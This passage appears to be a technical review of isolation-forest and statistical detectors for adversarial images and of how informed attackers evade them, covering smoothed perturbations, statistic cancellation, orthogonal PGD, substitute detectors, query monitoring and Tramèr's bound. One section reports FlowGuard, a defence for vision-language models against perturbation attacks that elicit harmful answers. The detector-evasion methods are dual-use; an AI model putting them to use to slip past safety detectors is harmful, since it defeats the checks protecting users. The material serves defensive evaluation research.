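The forest was probably not fitted on clean images alone either, because Abhulimhen and colleagues set its contamination value to the expected share of attacked frames. Isolation forests are designed to find rare anomalies, but 39% of the video's frames were attacked. In the full collection, clean images would be the minority, and scikit-learn, which they used, doesn't accept a contamination value above 0.5.

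Neither study tests attackers who know about the detector. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume the attacker is unaware of it, and Abhulimhen and colleagues test only FGSM, leaving even iterative attacks to future work.

### Forests with other features

*On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbation* (2018) may be the closest precedent for using an isolation forest on simple image statistics. Lyapunov exponents, which come from chaos theory, measure how quickly small differences grow along a sequence. A forest fitted on the exponents of 200 clean images flagged all 100 attacked images in the test, but also 33 of 200 clean ones (16.5%). The test was small. It involved no tuning, so a better threshold might have reduced the false alarms.

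The newest forest detector uses the target model's outputs instead of image statistics. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, built FlowGuard to protect vision-language models. It runs the model on the question alone, on the image with a neutral prompt, and on both together, then compares the probabilities for the first word of each answer. Two features measure how far the combined answer departs from each of the other two. A third measures how well those two agree, and a fourth measures how much combining the inputs reduces the model's uncertainty.

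FlowGuard uses an isolation forest fitted on 10,000 ordinary pairs of images and questions. It had an AUC of 0.942 and a false-positive rate of 2.4%. On one set of harmful requests, a PGD-based attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255 made LLaVA give harmful answers 56.2% of the time, and FlowGuard lowered this to 6.4%. But on the same set without any attack, FlowGuard also lowered the rate of harmful answers from 38.2% to 3.2%. It may therefore be reacting largely to the request, so these results are weak evidence that it can detect the perturbation.

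Yeon and colleagues also fitted the same kind of detector on the model's long internal vectors instead of the four features. The PGD-based attack then succeeded 35.2% of the time, and the model's accuracy on harmless questions fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the four-feature detector. This supports fitting forest detectors on a few informative features.

The other comparison varied the threshold:

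| Contamination setting | False-positive rate | Attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| "auto" | 2.4% | 8.2% |

As expected with clean training data, the false-positive rate stays close to the contamination value. The "auto" setting only moves the threshold, so its false-positive rate of 2.4% should come with a success rate between 9.5% and 11.4%, not the reported 8.2%. That result must come from a different forest or different test inputs, so it isn't good evidence that "auto" finds a better threshold.

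Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023), in *ODDR*, used isolation forests to locate adversarial patches, which work like stickers, within a single image. They cut each image into overlapping squares and used a forest to find the most unusual ones. This method needs no clean training images, but it is unlikely to help against a faint perturbation that covers every square.

### The missing experiment

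The feature list in FeatureLens, from Yang and colleagues, comes close to the combination this method needs, but it has no raw pixel moments and its classifiers learn from labelled attacks. A direct test of a forest on all three kinds of statistic would be fairly cheap. Twelve features are enough to start:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Moments | Standard deviation, skewness, excess kurtosis |
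| Fourier | Energy shares of the middle and high bands, spectral entropy, ratio of power at the highest frequency to power at half that frequency |
| Gradient | Average squared neighbour difference, its ratio to the difference two pixels apart, error in predicting a pixel from its eight neighbours, kurtosis and entropy of neighbour differences |

The experiment could run as follows, once on CIFAR-10 and once on ImageNet:

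1. Fit a forest of 1,000 trees on 10,000 clean images and set its threshold on another 9,999. Both sets can come from the target model's training data, because these features don't depend on the model.
2. Attack new images with FGSM and PGD at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and with DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner at $\kappa = 0$, and AutoAttack. Save the results as ordinary image files and keep 1,000 attacks per setting that still fool the model.
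3. Test on 10,000 new clean images that have gone through the same processing. Report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, along with the AUC.
4. Repeat with separate forests for moments, Fourier features and gradient features, and with several random seeds.
5. Train a supervised classifier on the same 12 features, using separate attacked images.
6. Score clean images with random noise of the same size as each perturbation.

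With 1,000 attacks per setting, the true-positive rate would be accurate to about three percentage points. The false-positive rate would be less precise relative to its size. If the detector flags 10 of the 10,000 clean images, the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which is still far narrower than the range from AEAE's 100 images.

The supervised classifier would help explain a poor result. If it catches attacks that the forest misses, the features contain a useful signal that the forest isn't using but a different anomaly detector might. If both fail, the features need to change. The noise test would show whether the forest detects anything specific to attacks or just flags grainy images.

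The forest would probably do best on FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the prediction error should rise sharply. ImageNet looks much less promising. Lorenz and colleagues' supervised Fourier detector wrongly flagged an estimated 29% of clean ImageNet images at that budget, and a forest trained without attack examples is unlikely to do better with similar information. For Carlini-Wagner images and budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, the detection rate could easily be close to the false-positive rate.

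## How an attacker who knows the detector avoids it

An attacker who knows the detector has to make the target model give the wrong output while keeping the anomaly score below the threshold. The clean image usually passes the detector already, so the attacker only has to keep the few statistics the detector uses roughly the same.

### Smaller and smoother perturbations

In the toy row of pixels, cutting the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 lowers the rise in squared neighbour differences from 31% to 8%, and at 2/255 the rise is only 2%. Lorenz and colleagues' results showed that an attack on ImageNet can remain almost as effective after such a cut.

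Smoothing the perturbation works even at the full budget. The 31% rise assumes that each pixel's sign is independent. Suppose instead that neighbouring signs have the same correlation as neighbouring pixels, $\rho = 0.95$, so that the sign flips about once every 40 pixels. The relative rise is then

$$\frac{2\epsilon^2(1-\rho)}{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)} = \frac{\epsilon^2}{\sigma^2} \approx 1.6\%$$

The perturbation's spectrum now has the same shape as the photograph's, so the power at every frequency also rises by 1.6%. The average squared response of any linear filter therefore rises by 1.6% too, including the eight-neighbour prediction error, which rose 14.5-fold when the perturbation's signs were independent. Features that compare frequencies, such as each band's share of the power, don't change.

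The attack still leaves some evidence in flat areas. On a perfectly even sky, occasional sign flips raise the entropy of neighbour differences from 0 to 0.13, compared with 1.04 for independent signs.

Smoothing the perturbation weakens the attack if the target model relies on fine detail. In a linear model whose weights have equal size and random signs, a perturbation that keeps one sign for 40 pixels at a time has about an eighth of the full effect. Real classifiers are more sensitive to smooth changes than this linear model. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that the Carlini-Wagner attack found near-optimal perturbations using low frequencies alone, unless the range of frequencies was too narrow. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found leading ImageNet defences about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models, which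 suggests that the defences' apparent robustness depended on attacks using high frequencies. Smoothing probably weakens the attack more on CIFAR-10, where Maiya and colleagues found that ordinary models respond mostly to higher frequencies.

Vision-language models are also vulnerable to perturbations in a chosen frequency band. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) perturbed high frequencies to change models' judgements of whether an image was real, and middle frequencies to make their captions less informative. Their method needs only the model's answers. It tries several faint perturbations, keeps the one that changes the answer most, and repeats.

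### Cancelling a statistic

An attacker can also let the perturbation change a statistic and then add a correction. At 8/255, independent signs raise the toy row's variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2+\epsilon^2$. Multiplying every pixel's distance from the mean by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}} \approx 0.992$$

restores the variance exactly. This is a contrast reduction of 0.8%, which moves a typical pixel by about half a brightness level.

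The correction has little effect on the other statistics, reducing the rise in squared differences only from 31% to 29%. A faint blur works better for these. If each pixel takes about 6% of its value from each of its two neighbours, squared differences return to their average for clean images. In the linear model with random signs, the perturbation keeps 88% of its effect after this blur.

| Change to the toy row | Variance | Squared neighbour differences | Power at the highest frequency |
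|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | +1.6% | +31% | +61% |
| Independent signs, then lower contrast | 0 | +29% | +59% |
| Independent signs, then faint blur | +0.2% | 0 | −5% |
| Same correlation as the image | +1.6% | +1.6% | +1.6% |
| Same correlation, then lower contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker uses a smooth perturbation and lowers the contrast slightly, the average power at every frequency is the same as in the clean row. A detector that uses only variance, Fourier power and average squared differences then cannot detect the attack.

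Corrections use up part of the perturbation budget. The blur changes a typical pixel of the clean row by 1.7 levels, and more at sharp edges, so an attacker limited to eight levels has to start with a weaker perturbation. Real photographs also have structure that the toy row lacks. Fixing a dozen statistics by hand would be tedious, but an optimiser can do it automatically.

### One loss for two goals

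The usual approach adds the detector's score to the attack's loss:

$$\min_{x'}\ L(f(x'),t) + \lambda\, g(x') \quad \text{such that } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the target model, $t$ is the output the attacker wants, and $L$ is small when the model outputs $t$. The function $g$ is the anomaly score minus the threshold, so an image passes when $g$ is negative. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the detector term counts in the optimisation.

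Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, measured how this kind of weight affects an attack. Their loss compares attacked and natural images by their values inside the target network. With a weight of 1, every attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded, and a test on 300 attacked images at a time raised an alarm in 20% of trials. A weight of 32 reduced alarms to 6% and attack success to 97%. A weight of 128 reduced alarms to 0.3%, but only 58% of attacks succeeded.

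Finding a good weight can be difficult. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* describes the main failure as "perturbation waste", in which the optimiser keeps lowering a detector score that already passes while the classifier still gives the correct label. A weight that suits the start of the search may also be wrong later on. The classifier and detector gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards fooling the classifier undoes progress towards evading the detector.

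One remedy is to work on a single goal at a time. If the classifier isn't fooled yet, the attack takes a step on the classifier's loss, and otherwise it takes a step on the detector's score. Orthogonal projected gradient descent also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If $u$ is the best direction for fooling the classifier and $v$ is the best direction for lowering the anomaly score, the attack moves along

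$$u_\perp = u - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Suppose there are only two pixels, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$. A step along $u$ undoes 80% of an equally long step along $v$. The formula gives $u_\perp = (0.36, 0.48)$. A step in that direction makes 60% as much progress on the classifier as an equally long step along $u$, but leaves the anomaly score unchanged, at least for small steps. If $u$ and $v$ were exact opposites, $u_\perp$ would be zero.

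An image that evades one measurement can still be unusual by another. When Kaya and colleagues made adversarial images match natural ones at the network's fifth layer, a test at that layer raised an alarm in only 3% of trials, but a test at the fourteenth layer raised one in every trial. Matching all the layers at once solved this, and each step took only 30–40% longer than an ordinary PGD step. The same applies to image statistics, so an informed attacker would put every feature the detector uses into the loss.

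### Few statistics, many pixels

An attacker has little room to both fool the classifier and avoid the detector in a two-pixel image, but a 224 by 224 color photograph has 150,528 pixel values. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the feature vector by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. With 51 features, requiring $J\delta = 0$ rules out at most 51 independent directions and leaves at least 150,477. If the attack's gradient has no special relation to those 51 directions, removing its components along them reduces its squared length by about 0.03%.

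Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much such restrictions cost an attacker. They confined perturbations to a random subspace with $m$ of the image's $d$ dimensions. For a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation grows in $L_2$ length by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{d/m}$$

An attacker who loses 51 of the 150,528 dimensions needs a perturbation 0.02% longer. Even an attacker left with 1% of the dimensions needs one only ten times as long, which may still be invisible. The result also holds for deep networks if their decision boundaries are flat enough, and a smaller subspace requires a flatter boundary. Fawzi and colleagues found that the result accurately predicted the behaviour of real networks.

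This is a strong argument against relying on a short feature vector, but it can fail in several ways. A detector's builder chooses features that attacks tend to change, so the directions the detector constrains aren't random. If the attack's gradient lies mostly along those directions, the attacker loses far more than 0.03% by removing them, as in the two-pixel example.

Another problem is that many useful statistics are nonlinear. When the signs are independent of the photograph, the first-order change in squared neighbour differences averages zero, and the entire 31% rise comes from the squared term that the approximation $J\delta$ omits. Cancelling a relative rise of $r$ in a filter's average squared response requires a correlation of $-\sqrt{r}/2$ between the filtered perturbation and the filtered photograph. For neighbour differences, this is −0.28, which is easy to arrange. For the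 eight-neighbour prediction error, where $r$ is 13.5, it would be −1.84, which is impossible because a correlation cannot go below −1. Even at −1, the average squared prediction error would still be about seven times its clean value.

At 8/255, then, an attacker can't hide such a rough perturbation from this feature, however many pixels there are, and has to make it smoother or smaller. At 2/255, the required correlation is −0.46, which is possible. The attacker also doesn't have to restore the clean value exactly, because the threshold has to let through photographs with more texture.

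A tight budget can also stop the attacker. FGSM uses the whole budget at nearly every pixel, so any correction made to avoid the detector weakens the attack. Attacks on undefended models usually don't need the whole budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, needed only about a third of the standard $L_2$ budget on an ordinary CIFAR network. Attacks on a robust model have much less budget to spare. When Kaya and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a limit of 0.03, only 42% of attacks succeeded, and the test on 300 images raised an alarm in 37% of trials. Raising the limit to 0.07 increased these figures to 82% and 46%.

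### A score made of steps

An isolation forest seems to pose a different obstacle, because its score changes in steps. Each split compares a feature with a threshold, so a tiny change to the image usually doesn't alter the image's path through any tree. The score's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow.

The score changes in steps, but this gives little protection because the steps are small. In a forest of 100 trees fitted with 256 images per tree, lengthening the path by one split in one tree lowers a score of 0.5 by about 0.0003. Over larger changes, the score has a slope. In the five-photograph example, the expected score falls steadily as the neighbour difference drops from 30 to 24.

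The attacker may not need the forest, because if a clean image $x$ passes the detector, the attack can replace the anomaly score with $\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|^2$, the squared distance between the feature vectors of $x$ and the adversarial image $x'$. Variance, Fourier magnitudes and Sobel responses have usable gradients. An attacker can replace histograms and counts, which don't, with smooth approximations, as *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* did for the SPAM features from steganalysis.

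An attacker can also train a small neural network to imitate the detector, then attack that network. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) proposes such a substitute for detectors that monitor internet traffic, and names isolation forests as a kind of model that is hard to optimise against without one. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fits its substitute using only the output probabilities of the model under attack. It also compares the attack with random noise of the same size, which helps show whether the substitute gives the attacker a useful direction for changing the input.

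Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tried this approach on a detector of manufacturing defects. The detector measures the distance between each patch of an image and the most similar patch from a few normal images. The most similar patch can switch abruptly as the image changes, which makes the gradients too noisy to use, so they trained a small network on 50 other normal images to predict the distances. PGD against this network at 8/255 lowered the real detector's AUC from 0.975 to 0.258. This result overstates what an attacker could do by hiding defects alone, because the attack also made the normal images look defective.

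An attacker who can see the anomaly score doesn't need a substitute model. The attacker can make small random changes to the image, check how the score changes and keep the useful ones. Restricting the search to smooth changes makes it more manageable. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), an attack that uses a classifier's output scores, draws its random changes from 9,408 low-frequency components of a 150,528-value image (6.25%). In Fawzi and colleagues' theory, a random subspace of that size would require a perturbation four times as long as one in the full space. The increase is probably smaller for low frequencies, since near-optimal low-frequency attacks exist for ordinary classifiers.

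### Hiding from outlier detectors in general

In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) tested isolation forests against a different threat, data poisoning, in which the attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training set. They planted two such examples among 40 ordinary ones in each of three datasets, which covered spam, credit applications and congressional votes. The isolation forest gave the planted examples the highest anomaly scores on all three datasets, as did a one-class support vector machine and a check of the distance to the nearest ordinary example.

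Frederickson and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for unusual examples from the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{x_c}\ W(x_c) - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c)$$

where $W$ is the damage done by the planted example $x_c$, $\Lambda$ is how much of an outlier it is, and $\phi$ is the weight of the penalty. They based $\Lambda$ on distance to the nearest ordinary example and not on the forest itself. Even so, the planted examples lost their place at the top of the ranking in nearly all cases, for the forest as well as the other detectors. This is only modest evidence of evasion, since an example can rank below the top and still exceed a threshold.

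Avoiding detection also made the attack weaker. On artificial data, one planted example lowered a classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% when there was no detector, but only to about 94% when the attacker stayed within the limits of a distance check. Attacks on images may weaken less, because there are so many pixels to adjust.

Abrupt changes can also hinder an attacker. When Frederickson and colleagues used a penalty based on the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, the search often got stuck because that neighbour kept changing. They switched to the simpler distance limit, much as an image attacker can switch to a smooth substitute.

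In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) tested statistical detection on text embeddings, including against adaptive attackers, and concluded that it is a useful first filter but should not be relied on for security.

### Hidden features

A defender can try to hide which statistics the detector uses. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) tested this on detectors of two kinds of photo editing, contrast enhancement and median filtering. The attacker knew the 686 SPAM features, the training data and the type of classifier, but not which random subset of the features the detector used.

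Attacks on a detector with all 686 features always succeeded. When Chen and colleagues transferred the attacked images to detectors with 20 secret features, the success rate fell to 36–55% for contrast enhancement and 29–59% for median filtering. Attacks that went further past the full detector's boundary succeeded more often. Without an attack, the 20-feature detectors missed at most 1.3% of edited images, so the added security came with little loss of accuracy.

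The defence works because the best direction for evading all 686 features together is often a poor one for evading a particular 20 of them. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack on the average of 50 or 100 detectors with different random subsets of the features, and it did no better than the attack on the full detector. However, they assumed the attacker couldn't query the real detector, and queries could reveal which features it uses.

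Keeping the choice of features secret is less promising for a short vector of image statistics. A defender can choose five features from 12 in only 792 ways, and an attacker can try to keep all 12 normal. In the toy row, a smooth perturbation with a slight contrast reduction restores every average power statistic, whichever ones the defender chose. Secret features help most when they measure something the attacker hasn't thought to control.

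### Randomness

Randomising the detector for each image makes its response harder to predict. Khan and Krawczyk's defence shifts the image by a few random pixels several times and takes the median of the resulting distance maps. It also passes the image's features through a small network trained to undo perturbations. Together, these two steps raised the AUC under attack from 0.258 to 0.762. An attacker who averaged gradients over ten random shifts and included the extra network in the attack lowered it to 0.671.

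Most of that protection apparently came from the network, which alone gave an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.537 for the random shifts alone. Shifts would protect a detector based on image statistics even less, because histograms and Fourier magnitudes hardly change when an image moves by a few pixels.

A random threshold would make borderline images riskier for the attacker, who can respond by aiming for a lower anomaly score. It would also make decisions on clean images less consistent. The randomness in an isolation forest offers little protection because averaging many trees removes most of it, so an attacker can fit another forest on similar photographs and expect similar scores.

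### Watching for repeated queries

An attacker who learns by querying has to submit many similar images, and an operator can look for them. The operator can also slow the attacker down by returning only "accepted" or "refused" instead of the score. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that attacks that rely only on decisions often need tens of thousands of very similar queries.

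Attackers can evade earlier systems for spotting such queries by spreading the queries over many accounts or adding random changes that make them look less alike. These systems may also flag honest users who submit many similar images, such as frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues therefore first look for similar images using a comparison with secret random settings. They then check whether the target model's output probabilities are related from one query to the next, as they tend to be when an attacker chooses each image based on the model's last output.

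This method detected up to 100% of query attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%. The best earlier system in the comparison detected 97%, with a false-positive rate of 42%. The method also remained effective against an attack designed to disguise its queries. A 6% false-positive rate is high for automatic bans, but it could be acceptable for choosing which query histories to investigate.

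Query monitoring does not stop an attacker who prepares the image elsewhere. Someone with a copy of the target model and a good guess at the detector's features can build substitutes for the model and the detector, prepare the image using them, and submit only the finished version. An isolation forest is especially easy to imitate because it needs only clean photographs and a short list of statistics.

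### Training against evasion

A defender can also train the detector on attacks designed to evade it. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), the attacker and defender take turns, with the attacker searching for images the detector accepts and the defender updating the detector to catch them. This requires a supervised detector with trainable parameters. An isolation forest places its splits at random, so the defender can use evasive images only to choose the features and threshold.

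## Testing a detector against informed attackers

A detector is difficult to test against an attacker who knows how it works, because a failed attack may mean either that the detector is strong or only that the attack was weak. Many published detectors looked secure until someone wrote a better attack.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including Hendrycks and Gimpel's principal-component detector, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker was unaware of the detector. The second knew what kind of detector was in place and how it was trained, but had neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. The third had full knowledge of the detector.

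Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against the unaware attacker. The inventors had often tested on weak attacks such as FGSM. One detector, a small network that takes the classifier's internal layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. Another detector, kernel density estimation, measures how close an image's internal representation lies to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, it rated the attacked image as more normal than the original 80% of the time.

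Attackers with full knowledge beat all ten detectors. Five of the detectors made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets. The table shows the results for five of the ten on MNIST. Without a detector, the attack moves an MNIST image by an average $L_2$ distance of 2.05.

| Detector | Attacks stopped, unaware attacker | Average distance, full knowledge |
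|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label in the classifier | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Blurring the image first | 80% | 2.05 |
| Kernel density estimation | Effective, no rate given | 3.81 |
| Random dropout | 75% | 3.68 |

A detector's detection rate against unaware attackers is a poor guide to how well it protects against informed ones. The two detectors with the highest known detection rates forced the attacker to move images only 10 to 13% further. People begin to notice the changes to a digit at a distance of about 3.8. On CIFAR-10, the changes stayed invisible to people whichever detector was attacked.

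The dropout detector shows how a test can overstate robustness. It switches off random parts of the network, runs the image 30 times and flags it if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this variation to the function their attack was optimising, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. The variation depends on the network's output probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced the attack's goals. They then attacked several fixed versions of the randomised network at once, aiming for the same wrong label from all of them, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this attack needed a distance of 1.1, which they report is about five times the distance needed against an undefended network. That made dropout the strongest of the ten detectors.

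Limiting the attacker's knowledge weakened the attacks only slightly. To simulate this limit, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one protected model on each half, and used only one model to build attacks on the other. Against the detector with the extra label, 98% of the attacks also worked on the other model. Their distance was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither model had a detector. Against kernel density estimation, an attacker who had only a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge. Someone building an isolation forest can run the same test by fitting a second forest to different clean images and using it to build attacks on the first.

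They advised anyone proposing a detector to use strong iterative attacks, attack the detector itself, test on more than MNIST, and release the code. They also asked for the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, because a useless detector can have the same accuracy as a useful one. A detector with 60% accuracy on a balanced test could catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, which is useful, or catch every attack but flag 80% of clean images.

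### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Published results for robust classifiers are easier to judge than those for detectors, because researchers have attacked the best classifiers for years. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a way to compare the two. He proved that anyone with a detector robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ can build a classifier robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon/2$, although it would be too slow to use in practice.

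Take the detector and its target model as one system that either returns a label or rejects the image. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean image $x$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts $x$ and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.

The new classifier receives an image $z$, which may be an attacked copy of $x$, and works as follows:

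1. Run the system on $z$. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $z$, search all the images within distance $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $z$. If the system accepts $z$, its label is correct, because $z$ is well within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $z$, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and the system accepts $x$. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first. But

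$$d(x,x') \le d(x,z) + d(z,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and the system labels it correctly too. The classifier is therefore right in every case.

In a one-pixel example, the clean value is 100, the correct label is "cat" and $\epsilon$ is eight levels. The system labels values from 97 to 103 as cat, rejects the other values from 92 to 108, and labels 109 as dog. An attacker who can change the pixel by at most four levels submits 104, which the system rejects. The classifier then searches the values within four levels of 104, from 100 to 108. It returns cat because the only accepted values in that range are 100 to 103. If the attacker could move five levels, to 105, the search would run from 101 to 109 and might return dog, so the guarantee covers only changes of up to half of $\epsilon$.

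The same halving occurs in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search makes the classifier impractical because, for a CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of four brightness levels, it must check up to $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

False alarms matter because the proof relies on the system accepting $x$. If the detector flags the clean image, the search may find nothing. Without this condition, a detector that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust. Tramèr therefore counts each false alarm as a failure, along with each missed attack and each clean image that the target model mislabels:

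$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{miss rate} - \text{clean error}$$

This bound is pessimistic, since one image can fail in more than one way.

### Using the proof as a sanity check

A builder can put a detector's results into this formula and compare the answer with the best known classifier at half the budget. For example, Lorenz and colleagues' Fourier detector caught every attack tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a false-positive rate of about 4%. If the target model mislabels 5% of clean images and the detector does as well against every possible attack, the system's robust accuracy is at least 91%. That implies that a classifier with 91% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best one Tramèr found for CIFAR-10 without extra training data reached about 79%. Newer classifiers are probably better, so the comparison should use current figures. Still, a simple Fourier detector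 is unlikely to provide such a large advance, and it is much more likely that some other attack evades it.

Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Some of the gaps were very large. Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implied 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where the best classifier also reached 30%. Other gaps were unremarkable, such as 43% against 36%.

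The check can also expose a weak adaptive attack. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested informed attackers and reported missing at most 5% of attacks on MNIST at an $L_2$ distance of 8.9. That is further than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could replace a 3 with an ordinary 8. No detector can catch that substitution, so the attack in the test must have been far from the strongest possible.

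The theorem doesn't prove any of the 12 results false, since each could in principle be a real breakthrough, or unlimited computation might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts that computation would help, because the evidence so far points to a shortage of training data rather than computing power. A detector could also still work well against unaware attackers, since the theorem concerns the worst attack within the budget. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality that the proof needs. It also can't be applied to an AUC alone. A detector that passes the check may still be weak, since the check only catches implausibly good results.

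The proof also works in the other direction. A classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$, which rejects an image if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this relationship. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy Tramèr cites is 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255. So detection does seem easier than classification, but only by about a factor of two in perturbation size.

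### A verifier trained on adaptive attacks

Researchers now attack their own detectors more often. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) describes a detector, the "verifier", that starts as a copy of the target model. During training, an attack searches for images that fool the target model, mislead the verifier and resemble the wrong class in the target model's internal activations. The verifier then learns the correct labels of these images. In use, the verifier flags an image if it assigns too little probability to the target model's chosen label. Thresholds set on clean images give a false-positive rate of 5.1 to 5.6%.

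The test used 1,000 attacks per setting. Each had fooled the target model and was also optimised against the verifier. With 80-step PGD at 8/255, 57.2% of attacks evaded the verifier on CIFAR-10, 56.9% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 51.3% on STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). Two attacks with the same budget that were not used to train the verifier evaded it about as often. When attacks directly targeted four simpler detectors, based on the target model's confidence or internal activations, between 97% and 100% evaded them.

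Training on adaptive attacks accounted for most of the improvement. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, removing it raised the evasion rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. The increase was this large partly because the verifier starts as a copy of the target model, so without training on attacks it tends to make the same mistakes. The activation patterns in the paper's title contributed less. Without them, the verifier was less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, but 51.1% of attacks evaded it, compared with 57.2% with them.

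A Carlini-Wagner-style attack with an $L_2$ limit of 3.0 evaded the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 37.6% on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a weakness against a different type of perturbation. Image size probably matters too. The limit allows a typical change of about 14 brightness levels on a CIFAR-10 image, well above the eight used in training, but fewer than five on an STL-10 image at its original 96 by 96 pixels.

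These results are modest but believable. The formula above gives a robust accuracy of about 30% on CIFAR-10, far below what classifiers already reach at 4/255. The verifier stopped about 43% of attacks at 8/255. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' robust network from 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, though its accuracy on clean images was lower.

The simpler detectors had AUCs as low as 0.006 under attack, so the attacked images scored as more normal than almost every clean one. Flagging images that score as unusually normal would not stop an informed attacker, who would aim for the middle of the range. Carlini and Wagner did this against kernel density estimation by setting the target to the median score of the training images.

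### Two tests that may overstate robustness

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), published a month earlier by the same two researchers, examines what happens to a detector when an operator replaces the target model. A detector that reads the model's internal layers usually stops working, and reusing one unchanged gave an average AUC of 0.30. GraphRectify keeps most of the old detector and trains a small adapter to translate the new model's activations.

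The tests covered three datasets, three changes of model, five amounts of training data, five versions of the detector, four attacks and three random seeds, for a total of 2,700 results. Each attack had a budget of 8/255 and gave equal weight to fooling the new model and lowering the detector's score. The attacks cut the new model's accuracy from 85% on clean images to 9%. GraphRectify had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch, but with a fixed threshold GraphRectify was right only 70.8% of the time.

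The attacks on GraphRectify may not have been as strong as possible. The simplest, one-step FGSM, was the hardest to detect, with an AUC of 0.836, and the 100-step attack was the easiest, at 0.912. More steps should help an attacker, so the longer attacks may have used the extra steps to increase the error of a model they had already fooled, instead of evading the detector. The loss for fooling the model has no upper limit in three of the four attacks, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried only one weighting between that loss and the loss for evading the detector. In the verifier study, 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10 evaded a detector that also used internal activations. The detectors differ, but a stronger attack would probably lower GraphRectify's AUC considerably.

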